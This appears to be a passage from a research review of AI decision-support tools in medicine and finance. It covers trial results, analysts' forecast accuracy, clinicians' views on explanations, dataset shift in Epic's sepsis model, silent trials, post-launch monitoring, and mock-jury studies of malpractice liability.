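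Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reverses the direction of the difference because the mix of clinics differed between the two groups. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the group with the tool and 401 in the other.

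The trial is stronger evidence against a large benefit than against a small one. Its designers had planned for the tool to halve treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Most primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the true effect lies between 13 fewer failures and one more per 1,000 patients.

As in the earlier study, the notes improved. The odds of an expert panel agreeing more strongly that the diagnosis was appropriate were 74% higher with the tool, but the tool did not detectably change how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics correctly for fever or diagnosed high blood pressure. These results strengthen the suspicion that some of the earlier gain was in how clinicians wrote their notes rather than in the care they gave. They don't prove it, because for each condition, few patients in the trial had a form that the tool could have helped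 with.

The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It considered about 92% of them wholly or mostly safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28.4%. Underreliance was therefore the more common problem, as it was in many of the experiments when people received good advice.

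This time clinicians had no added incentives to act on the alerts. The trial is a fair test of the software under ordinary conditions, but it cannot show whether the coaching and rankings used in March would have changed patients' outcomes. Clinicians were also randomly reassigned at the start, so some in the control group had probably used the tool until the previous week. If they had learned anything lasting from it, the comparison between the groups may have been less clear.

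### Whether skills grow or fade

Korom and colleagues believe the tool taught clinicians something. At the start of their study, the model's first check of at least one part of the record came back red in 45% of visits by clinicians with the tool. By the end, this had fallen to 35%, while the rate for clinicians without it stayed between 45% and 50%. Since a first check comes before any feedback on that part of the record, the clinicians with the tool seem to have learned to avoid mistakes the model had flagged before.

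They could also have learned to write notes that pass the model's checks. Nobody tested this by taking the tool away and having physicians assess the clinicians' unaided work. Even if the learning was real, it happened over eleven weeks, with a tool that commented only after the clinician had typed something. Clinicians get more practice at forming their own view that way than with a tool that points out an abnormality while they are still looking.

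Worry about lost skill has centred on colonoscopy, where a doctor searches the bowel for growths. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. This observational study compared how well doctors at several centres detected growths without AI before and after the centres introduced it. Agweyu and colleagues cite it when they warn that sustained reliance on automated reasoning could erode clinicians' skills.

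A study of this kind rightly measures the unaided work of doctors who have grown used to AI help. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the AI's effect from the effects of other changes over the same period. If the later patients were younger or the doctors busier, detection could fall without anyone losing skill. If doctors choose when to switch the AI off, the unaided cases may also differ from the rest. Wang and Baiocchi's measure of lost skill avoids the first problem by comparing two groups of doctors over the same period. Penda could run that comparison with little extra work, since it already controls who sees the alerts and its software records them even when it doesn't show them.

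### Analysts with more to read

Studies of daily use in finance have less data. Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Generative AI for Analysts*, had no logs of analysts' clicks, so they inferred AI use from published reports. In December 2023, the financial data company FactSet launched Mercury, an assistant that answers questions in plain language from FactSet's databases and draws charts. Brokerage analysts name their data sources in their reports, and Xue and colleagues treated a report as exposed to AI if it cited FactSet after the launch.

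The sample contained 46,853 pairings of a report with a company it covered. The reports came from 413 teams of analysts at 21 brokerages and dated from January 2022 to October 2024. The method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in reports that do not cite FactSet from the change in reports that do. Before controls, the average number of distinct sources in FactSet reports rose from about 19 to 24 after the launch, while the average for other reports stayed roughly flat. With controls for the company, analyst, brokerage and date, reports exposed to Mercury had 26% more sources, 24% more topics and 21% more methods of analysis. They were also more likely to appear within three days of a company's earnings announcement.

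The forecasts in them became less accurate relative to those of other analysts. The study's measure of accuracy is:

relative accuracy = (median error of all analysts − this analyst's error) / standard deviation of all analysts' errors

Suppose the median forecast of a company's earnings per share is off by 10 cents, the standard deviation of the errors is 5 cents, and one analyst is off by 8 cents. That analyst scores (10 − 8) / 5 = 0.4. Exposure to Mercury lowered the score by 0.157 on average, which in this example would raise the analyst's error from 8 cents to about 8.8. Investors also reacted less to the reports, with abnormal trading around them down 21%.

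The accuracy loss was concentrated among analysts who covered many companies, worked in small teams or revised forecasts for several companies on the same day. Analysts with more time showed little or no loss. The exposed reports also contained more conflicting signals, such as one source pointing to higher earnings and another to lower earnings. Analysts have to resolve each conflict before settling on a forecast.

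Xue and colleagues checked whether the information itself had got worse by training a standard machine-learning model to forecast earnings from the signals in each report, the company's accounts and other analysts' recent forecasts. The model was slightly more accurate than the analysts, and its accuracy did not fall for the exposed reports. They conclude that once AI made information easy to collect, analysts were limited more by their attention than by access to information.

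That conclusion is plausible, though the machine did not do quite the same job. It received tallies of positive and negative signals that GPT-4o-mini had extracted from the reports, and did not check whether the figures were correct. If Mercury sometimes supplied a wrong number that a busy analyst missed, the tallies might look normal even though the analyst's forecast became less accurate. Xue and colleagues found that signals in the exposed reports predicted earnings as well as before, which is evidence against widespread errors but not against occasional ones. Overloaded analysts and those who miss errors both need more time to check, so a brokerage might respond to both problems in the same way.

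Haste seems a less likely cause, since the accuracy loss was no greater in the reports that came out soonest.

The weakest step is inferring AI use from a citation. An analyst can cite FactSet without opening Mercury, and one who never cites FactSet may be using ChatGPT. Such mistakes would usually make the effects look smaller than they are. A more serious problem is that the share of reports citing FactSet rose from about 25% to nearly 50%, so the group after the launch differed from the group before. But the results were similar when Xue and colleagues left out analysts who had switched, and software that detects AI-written text flagged more of the reports citing FactSet after the launch.

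They also ran placebo tests, repeating the analysis with reports that cited the rival vendors Bloomberg, Refinitiv or Capital IQ. Those reports did not change in the same way, so it is unlikely that analysts everywhere were writing longer reports in 2024. The tests can't rule out some other change at FactSet or among its customers.

Other research has found that AI makes analysts' forecasts more accurate, including a study by Bertomeu and colleagues (2025) of Italian analysts during the month when Italy banned ChatGPT. Xue and colleagues suggest that a general chatbot mostly saves time on routine work, whereas Mercury gives the analyst more material to consider. If so, a brokerage should be careful about adding a research tool without reducing the number of companies each analyst covers.

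### What clinicians say about explanations

Researchers interview users to learn why they acted as they did, which records like these rarely show. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about a tool that warns of a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead. The clinicians valued explanations most for complex or unfamiliar cases and saw little need for them in simple decisions such as allocating beds. They thought junior staff would use explanations to learn, while senior staff would want them mainly when the AI's output differed from what they expected.

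The interviewers also showed participants conflicting explanations of correct warnings about two patients. For each warning, two different methods were used to identify the three main reasons. For one patient, the first method's top reason matched the vital sign that had set off the alarm, and none of the second method's reasons did. For the other patient, both methods identified the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

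Most of the clinicians were not troubled, as long as the warning was accurate. They would examine the patient anyway, and one doctor pointed out that different evidence often leads to the same conclusion. But the same doctor said that information that seemed out of context would be enough "to make me less certain". Another preferred one method because it "fits with my ground truth", a habit that the radiology review warned about.

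Their tolerance is reasonable if a warning only serves to send someone to the bedside, but it would be riskier if the explanation also determined what the clinician looked for there. The interviews can't show how clinicians would respond to a false alarm, because every warning in them was correct. On a real ward, nobody knows at the time whether a warning is accurate, so a nurse can't check the condition "provided that it is accurate".

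Clinicians also say that their trust in a tool depends on their experience with it. Eleven of the 14 in Australia mentioned repeated use, consistent performance or seeing how patients fared. Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, report similar views from 16 people who provide HIV care in South Carolina, including doctors, pharmacists and social workers. These providers said that their trust was conditional and would develop over time, and that an explanation had to help them do something for the patient. They also wanted the tool to reflect patients' social circumstances, which were central to their own judgement of risk.

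None of the Australian clinicians had used AI-based decision support, and the HIV clinicians saw a mock-up showing three patients, with no model running behind it. Their accounts are good evidence of what would make them willing to try a tool, but weaker evidence of how their trust would change after a year of using one.

The staff at Penda, who had used their tool, told Obong’o and colleagues that their confidence in it had grown with time, which agrees with the logs. But greater confidence is not always better founded. Over the same months, clinicians adopted more than half of the potentially harmful recommendations that reviewers found. One reason may be that people learn to trust a tool that agrees with them. Twelve of the 14 Australian clinicians said that agreement with their own thinking fostered trust. Users could therefore come to trust a tool that always agreed with them, even though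 it would correct none of their mistakes.

### Wishes compared with behaviour

Some clinicians say they prefer short explanations, and records of use show a similar preference. Half of the Australian clinicians wanted explanations to be simple, concise and optional. Penda's staff could choose between a paragraph of feedback and a longer consultation with more of the reasoning and some teaching. The paragraph's share of visits with the tool rose from 39% in March 2024 to 58% in September, while the longer consultation's share fell from 15% to 9%.

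The match is poorer for disagreement, which is when senior clinicians say they most want an explanation. A red alert at Penda means the AI disagrees with the clinician, and it comes with a reason and a suggested action. But clinicians in the trial rejected the advice in nearly a quarter of cases, and the panel thought most of their responses unjustified. The Kenyan clinical officers and the Australian intensive care staff do very different jobs, so this does not show that anyone was insincere. But it suggests that giving clinicians a reason when the AI disagrees is not enough to get them to use it well. A clinician with a full waiting room may agree with the alert and still not have time to act on it.

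Satisfaction surveys are a poor substitute for such records. All 36 clinicians who answered Korom and colleagues' survey about AI Consult said that it had improved the quality of their care, and three quarters said the improvement was substantial. But only 63% of those with the tool replied, and people who dislike a tool may be less likely to reply. A few comments were more useful than the scores. One clinician complained that the tool turned red over an injection even when the notes explained that the patient was vomiting and could not keep tablets down, a problem that a developer can fix and that no error rate would have revealed.

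Finance professionals gave explanations a lower priority. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) reports interviews with 20 of them, including executives, developers and regulators. They said a system had to be accurate and compliant, or it was a liability however transparent it was. Speed and cost determined whether it was practical. Adoption depended on ease of understanding, because this affected whether people trusted the system, used it and could defend its output.

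These priorities are sensible for someone deciding what a bank should buy. They are a weaker guide to how employees use the tool when a loan decision is due and the explanation is one click away. Fewer than half of Chan's volunteer lenders chose to see an explanation. A bank could therefore buy a system partly because it is easy to understand and still find that few employees open the explanations. It could check this in its own logs, which would be more reliable than asking employees.

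Accuracy may not work as a precondition in practice either. In a 2025 survey by Christ and colleagues, which Xue and colleagues cite, 55% of analysts were concerned about accuracy or bias in AI's output, and only 9% said AI had improved the accuracy of their forecasts. Yet citations of FactSet roughly doubled after it added AI, while the forecasts in reports citing it became relatively less accurate. Analysts may have had other reasons to choose FactSet, such as its price. They also could not easily notice the decline, which appears only when thousands of forecasts are compared with the earnings that companies later reported. A brokerage that wants to hold its tools to a standard of accuracy would have to make that comparison itself, using forecasts and results it already has.

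## Studies of tools moved to new settings

A tool that performs well where its developers tested it can perform badly elsewhere, even if nobody changes its code. The people it assesses may be different, the same facts about them may predict a different outcome, or staff may be using it for a different task.

### Changes of population, relation and purpose

Two forms of dataset shift often happen together. In one, the population changes. For example, a cancer centre might install a sepsis model built at community hospitals. The centre's patients are sicker, and many have abnormal blood tests for reasons other than infection. In the other, the relation between inputs and outcome changes, so people with the same data no longer have the same risk as before. For example, a loan applicant's steady salary is no longer a good sign if a lockdown closes the employer.

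A tool can fail when it is used for a new purpose, even if the data stay the same. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an audit by Obermeyer and colleagues of a commercial algorithm that helped select patients for additional care. The algorithm used past health spending as a stand-in for illness. The health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so even an accurate forecast of spending would understate how ill Black patients are. As a result, the algorithm selected too few of them.

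### How prevalence changes what an alert means

Suppose an alert catches 80% of patients who have a condition (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 90% of the others unflagged (its specificity). Two hospitals each use it on 1,000 patients:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 100 (10%) | 20 (2%) |
| True alerts | 80 | 16 |
| False alerts | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 80 / 170 = 47% | 16 / 114 = 14% |
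| Cases missed | 20 | 4 |

A doctor who has worked at hospital A has learned, correctly, that nearly half of the alerts are true. Relying on that rate at hospital B would lead the doctor to treat many healthy patients. The change is not visible on the screen, because total alerts fall by only a third while true alerts fall by four fifths. Ten alerts with known outcomes would usually raise suspicion, since the doctor would expect about five to be true and would see one or two. But those ten may be spread over weeks, and the doctor may never learn the outcomes of some.

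A doctor who moves from hospital B to hospital A has the opposite problem. They learned to dismiss most alerts at B and would keep doing so at A, where almost half are true.

The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same at both hospitals, but they often change too, as they did with the most closely studied tool of this kind.

### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018. It scores each patient every 15 minutes, and each hospital sets the score that triggers an alert. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model before anyone had evaluated it independently.

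The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes a test of Epic's sepsis prediction model that Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published in 2021. They used 38,455 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model had an AUC of 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that a model scores a random patient who develops the condition above a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

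Much of the gap came from what Epic counted as success. Its developers identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset from when a clinician responded, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could "predict" sepsis from the actions of a doctor who already suspected it. The Michigan researchers excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but the two sides defined sepsis differently. Hospitals, though, wanted warnings about cases their staff had missed.

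Epic replied that the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up without the tuning a hospital should do first, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company said the researchers' low threshold suited a rapid response team, but ward doctors and nurses would want a higher one. It added that the model would probably still have identified 183 patients staff might otherwise have missed.

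Epic was right that the threshold should depend on the user. But a higher threshold would have missed even more cases than the two thirds the tool already missed, and no choice of threshold changes the AUC. The alerts would have helped the 183 patients, but the tool flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, or about 38 for each of those patients.

*Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, reports a later study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals. The model performed worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

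### The second version at several hospitals

In 2022 Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model that hospitals can tune on their own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it first. To compare the sites, the researchers found the cutoff score at each one that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

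| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis rate among patients analysed | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity at that score | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site, so Epic fixed much of the problem. But the same score still meant different things at different sites. With these thresholds, a patient who scored 20 would trigger an alert in Michigan and nowhere else. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have missed more than 40% of its cases.

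Predicting from prevalence alone would also have given the wrong result for two of the hospitals. Michigan's sepsis rate was more than twice MetroHealth's, yet a smaller share of the patients the tool flagged at Michigan had sepsis. The tool's specificity was much lower there, probably because very sick patients without sepsis look a lot like patients with it.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, found the same pattern between age groups. They ran the new version without local tuning at three Boston-area hospitals. Sepsis was ten times as common among patients over 69 as among those under 34 (7.0% and 0.7%), but only 13.7% of the older patients the model flagged had sepsis, compared with 22.9% of the younger ones. Specificity was 67.8% in the older group and 99.2% in the younger one. A doctor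 who moves from a geriatric ward to a general one in the same hospital could therefore misjudge the alerts.

Tuttle and colleagues also show how much a tool's measured accuracy depends on the way researchers count. Most studies take one score per patient, often the highest, and by that method the AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. When the researchers instead tested each hour whether a recent score predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. The hourly count is closer to what a nurse experiences. Wong and colleagues found a higher AUC, 0.75 to 0.85, for individual predictions over the next 12 hours. Local tuning may explain some of the difference, but the two teams also calculated the AUC differently.

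The studies also disagree about muting repeated alerts. Wong and colleagues recommend muting because silencing a patient's alerts for eight hours greatly reduced the number of alerts. Tuttle and colleagues found that an eight-hour silence lowered the AUC to 0.53, probably because an early false alarm suppressed later, better-timed alerts. A hospital should therefore test its muting rule along with the model.

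Old versions can stay in use for a long time. According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

### Chatbots with no single purpose

A sepsis score is used for one task, so researchers can count its errors. A general-purpose chatbot has no fixed population, outcome or threshold, and a doctor can switch it from summarising a letter to choosing a dose by typing another sentence. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* that a broadly capable model is not automatically clinically competent in every context.

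The trials in which doctors diagnosed written cases with GPT-4 or GPT-4o provide little evidence about how well the same models would draft discharge letters or check prescriptions.

*Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), a review of how clinical AI performs after development, describes problems found in two radiology studies. In one, on brain MRI, a language model's help improved readers' average accuracy and speed but also led them to change some correct decisions to wrong ones. In the other, a model sometimes reasoned correctly and then reached the wrong conclusion.

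Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, estimate that 31.5% of American hospitals had a language model in their records system in 2024. Among hospitals that used simpler predictive models but did not test most of them locally for accuracy or bias, or monitor most of them after launch, 28% were already using generative AI. The survey covered only systems that hospitals had installed, so it leaves out doctors who consult a public chatbot on their own phones. Use beyond a tool's stated purpose is probably most common and hardest to study among these doctors.

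### Banks' models in the pandemic

Covid-19 suddenly changed the relation between inputs and outcomes in lending, creating conditions that were absent from the training data of banks' machine-learning models. The Bank of England surveyed 32 UK banks in August 2020, according to Central Banking's *Covid-19 highlighted machine learning model limits*. About 35% of them, or roughly 11 banks, said the pandemic had made their models perform worse, as Finextra reports in *Bank machine learning models hit hard by Covid*.

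The survey is good evidence that the problem was common, but a percentage of banks does not show how large the errors were, how many customers they affected or what they cost. The banks were also judging their own models.

In a recession, a model can still rank borrowers well but get their default risks wrong, as Pratama and Tseng's did. If the recession raises every borrower's risk by half, a bank that expected 500 defaults among 10,000 loans will have 750 and will have charged too little interest to cover them, but the model's AUC will not change. A change in the rules can also disrupt a model, as the cap on interest rates did at the Chinese lender.

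The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* sensibly concludes that banks need to monitor models more continuously instead of validating them once. Defaults are slow to appear, so a lender can get an earlier warning by also watching applications, for instance for a sudden rise in applicants who have just changed jobs.

### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model

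An older case shows what can happen when a bank approves a model in a hurry. In January 2012, JPMorgan's chief investment office changed how it calculated value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio might plausibly lose over a short period. The office held a very large position in credit derivatives, which later lost more than $6.2 billion, according to Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss* (2013).

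JPMorgan's new model understated the risk, and a risk committee approved it anyway. *CFO* magazine, summarising the bank's own investigation, reports that the bank never upgraded its systems to automate the calculation. Staff ran it on spreadsheets, which an internal review group called "error prone". Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reports that a mistake in one formula lowered the result.

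Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a summary of the later Senate investigation, adds that the change halved measured risk overnight. Another model had indicated that losses could reach $6.3 billion, but a risk manager dismissed the figure as "garbage".

The model did not select the trades, and a correct model might not have prevented them. But a risk measure that halves overnight should be explained before anyone relies on it, and the bank could have looked for an explanation by running the old and new models side by side. Better Markets' *JPMorgan Tells SEC New VaR Model Didn't Require Prior Disclosure* notes that the bank had reversed the change by the time of its quarterly report in May. Risk staff were best placed to object sooner, but CFO reports that some risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the office, and that its new chief risk officer was still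 learning the job.

### Running a tool silently first

Hospitals can make a similar comparison with a silent trial, in which the tool runs on current patients' data but nobody treating those patients sees its output. Researchers later compare the output with what happened to the patients.

The clearest evidence that a silent trial can reveal failures missed in tests on past data comes from Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, in Kwong, Erdman and colleagues' *The silent trial* (2022). The hospital had built a model that used ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys would need surgery. The model's AUC was 0.90 on past images but 0.50 in a silent trial on 523 kidneys in late 2020, where it labelled every kidney as obstructed.

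The team had several plausible explanations, including that the new patients were younger and that a different share of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. The researchers then noticed that the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the AUC to about 0.85, and the retrained model reached 0.91 on a further group of patients.

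No child's care depended on the faulty predictions. The team found a cause that clinicians could hardly have guessed from the screen. The model had only moved from an archive to the live system within the same hospital. The study covers one tool at one hospital, but it is unusually convincing because the team diagnosed the failure, repaired it and retested the tool.

A silent trial needs to include many people with the condition. At hospital B in the earlier example, 1,000 patients would include only 20 cases. If the tool caught 16 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. If it caught 160 of 200 cases among 10,000 patients, the range would narrow to about 74% to 85%. The three Boston hospitals, which had also run Epic's model silently, recorded 1,049 sepsis cases in 11 weeks. A small rural hospital might need years to record enough cases, so it would do better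 to pool its results with similar hospitals.

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials published between 2015 and 2025. Nearly all reported technical measures such as the AUC, but far fewer checked the tool's outputs against what clinicians established about the patients. Silent trials have no formal guidelines. Melissa McCradden, who leads a project to write some, wants the trials to become mandatory, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

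A silent trial can measure *a* in the new setting, but not *r* or *s*, because no clinician sees the advice. The hospital still needs to watch what staff do once the tool is in use.

### A one-page statement of tested uses

The results of local testing are most useful if staff can find them. A one-page statement can set out what a tool is for and what anyone has shown about it. For Epic's second version in Michigan, Wong and colleagues' findings would fill most of the page:

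| Entry | What the page would say |
|---|---|
| Task | Estimate the risk of sepsis in adults in the emergency department or on a ward |
| Meaning of "sepsis" | Organ dysfunction with suspected infection, judged partly from orders for cultures and antibiotics |
| Tested on | 32,642 encounters at one academic hospital, November 2024 to March 2025 |
| Result at a score of 14 | Catches 60% of cases; 13% of flagged patients have sepsis |
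| Known gap | No reliable score in the first hour without a blood count; 30% of sepsis cases fell into this gap |
| Not tested | Effect on deaths; performance without local tuning |

Nurses need to know about the gap in the first hour, which an AUC does not show. A low score means little if the patient has only just arrived and the laboratory results are not yet back.

An information sheet can mislead even when its figures are correct. The sheet Epic supplied with its original model gave the AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. This was correct by Epic's definition of sepsis, but a hospital that read only the numbers would have expected far too much of the model. Information sheets should therefore include definitions beside the results. It seems that no one has tested whether such a sheet changes how clinicians use a tool, and the experience with other kinds of explanation is a reason not to assume that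 it would.

### Tracking accuracy and overrides

After launch, a hospital or bank needs to track how often the tool is right and how often staff override it. If accuracy falls and overrides stay level, staff are probably following more bad advice. If overrides rise and accuracy stays level, staff may have become too suspicious of the tool or too busy, and the organization should ask them which it is.

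Averages can hide a tool's failures in a new setting. El Arab and colleagues describe studies in which a model still ranked patients well but its predicted percentages became less accurate, and in which the rate of false alarms varied with the make of the scanner.

An alert can also be recorded as false because it helped staff prevent the illness. Suppose that 47 of 100 alerts are true and that staff treat those patients early enough to prevent the illness in 20 of them. The records will show only 27 true alerts, and a developer who retrains the model on those records may teach it to ignore patients like the 20 it helped. The opposite error is possible with sepsis, because Wong and colleagues' definition depends partly on orders for cultures and antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to order both can therefore help create the case it predicted. They found no rise in recorded sepsis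 after the new version arrived, which suggests that this effect was small. A hospital could check for both errors by withholding the alerts from a random group of clinicians, as Penda did.

Many hospitals do not track their tools closely. Everson and colleagues found that 53.3% of those using predictive models monitored most or all of them after launch. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* gives a similar figure of 58.1% for hospitals using machine learning. It also reports that the share testing all or most of their models locally for accuracy rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024.

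It is harder to show that monitoring protects patients. El Arab and colleagues found only 18 studies of any kind that met their criteria, and almost no trials of monitoring systems. In one service they describe, monitoring led staff to change how images reached the software and to replace a model, but this doesn't show how patients would have fared without monitoring.

### A threshold for withdrawal and a named owner

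Monitoring only helps if someone acts on a bad result, so the hospital should decide in advance what result would make it switch the tool off. That limit has to allow for chance. Suppose a hospital sees 100 alerts a month and expects 47 to be true. If it set the limit at 45 true alerts, the tool would fall below it by chance in about three months out of ten. With a limit of 35, that would happen in less than one month in a hundred, and if the share of true alerts really dropped to 14%, the hospital would almost certainly see it in the first month.

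Ordinary variation in a tool's performance can be considerable. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* describes a Covid-19 diagnostic tool whose AUC averaged about 0.70 over 19 weeks but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 in different periods. The tool would have fallen below a limit of 0.70 for part of that time, although its overall performance held up. When a tool crosses a limit, the hospital can return it to silent running while someone looks for the cause, as the Toronto team did, instead of removing it permanently.

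Someone must also be responsible for monitoring a tool after launch. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* recommends that this responsibility be "explicitly assigned rather than assumed". Individual clinicians cannot do this monitoring because they see alerts one patient at a time and cannot see the overall error rate. Whoever is responsible should also be told about every update. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* advises considering a new validation whenever anyone changes the model, its prompts or its sources of knowledge. Giving a chatbot a new task should count as such a change, apart from any legal duties the task brings.

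The tool's owner needs enough authority to switch it off and should not gain from leaving it on. JPMorgan had risk limits and managers responsible for them. According to Insider Monkey, one group of risk measures reached about 270% of the permitted amount in early 2012, and the head of the office that held the position agreed to raise the limit.

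## Simulated juries, court cases and disputes over liability

If a doctor overrules an AI and the patient is harmed, a jury may have to decide whether the doctor was careless, with few earlier decisions to guide it. Most malpractice claims settle privately and the rest can take years, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Researchers have therefore asked members of the public to judge invented lawsuits.

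### When the AI found what the radiologist missed

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and four colleagues published the best-known of these experiments in *NEJM AI* in 2025. According to 2 Minute Medicine, the participants were 1,334 adults living in the US. They considered lawsuits against a radiologist who had misread a scan. In one case, the radiologist missed bleeding in the brain of a stroke patient, who suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, the radiologist missed lung cancer, and the patient died.

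Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) explains that the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One version did not mention AI. In the others, the radiologist used an AI that had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and some participants also learned how often the AI made mistakes. The results for the brain bleed included these:

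| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and its error rate | about 33% |
| AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that in the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the cancer, again more than when the AI had missed it.

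In the brain-bleed case, a correct AI flag turned about one participant in six against the radiologist. The radiologist seemed to fare slightly better, by six points, when the AI also missed the bleed, but at most about 270 people read each version, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

Bernstein suspects that people think of AI as magic that gets everything right. That may be part of the explanation, but a flag also gives a radiologist more reason to look again than they would have working alone, and a juror could fairly hold that against them. The unfairness comes from which cases reach court, because jurors would only hear about flags that were correct. False alarms make up 63% of the flags from the clot detector described at the start of this report, so a radiologist who dismissed every flag would usually be right.

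Telling participants the AI's error rate made them more lenient, whether the AI had found the abnormality or missed it. The relevant error rate depends on what the AI did. With the clot detector, only about 0.2% of unflagged scans contain a clot. A radiologist who missed a clot along with the AI would want jurors to know this because it suggests the clot was unusually hard to see. A radiologist who dismissed a correct flag would instead cite the 63%. The patient's lawyer could answer that the same tool finds 94% of clots. All three figures are correct, so a court that admits one should probably hear the others.

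### Reading the scan twice

The same team then tested whether the radiologist's way of working affects the verdict. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a brain bleed that the AI had flagged and the radiologist had ruled out. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the result. Among people given the first version, 106 of 142 (74.7%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) given the second.

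The second figure is close to the 56% in the version of the earlier experiment without AI, so the extra reading may remove most of the penalty for disagreeing. This is a little surprising, since the radiologist who read the scan twice also missed the bleed twice. Participants may have seen the second look as a sign of care or given the radiologist credit for forming an independent opinion. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because the extra look and the independent opinion were introduced together.

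It also doesn't show that reading twice protects patients. The physicians who judged heart sounds before seeing an AI's answer did no better than those who saw the answer first. A hospital could therefore adopt a procedure that takes radiologists longer and makes them easier to defend in court but finds no more bleeds. The hospital should test the procedure on its own scans before assuming that it also helps patients.

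### The incentive to agree with the AI

Grayson Baird, who worked on both studies, told Penn State that the consequences of disagreeing with AI are too severe for radiologists, and that patients then suffer the anxiety and discomfort of follow-up tests. Ordering tests for this reason is a form of defensive medicine, in which doctors order care mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

Suppose an AI flags 1,000 scans that look clear to the radiologist, and it is right about 10 of them. If the radiologist overrides every flag, 10 patients have an untreated bleed. If all 10 sued and juries decided as the participants did, the radiologist would lose about seven cases. Ordering a second scan for everyone would probably prevent those lawsuits. It would also mean 990 scans that find nothing, but few patients sue over an unnecessary scan.

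Without AI, the radiologist would still have lost five or six of the 10 cases, so most of the legal risk already existed. The AI's larger effect may be to create 1,000 recorded occasions on which the radiologist has to decide whether to take that risk. The extra scans also find 10 bleeds in this example, so whether they are wasteful depends on how often the flags are right. None of the mock-jury studies measured what radiologists do, so an increase in defensive medicine is still a prediction.

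### Judging a choice of treatment

Unlike a missed bleed, many medical decisions cannot be clearly identified as errors afterward. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a different one, her doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and she came to harm in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The physicians' views are relevant because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

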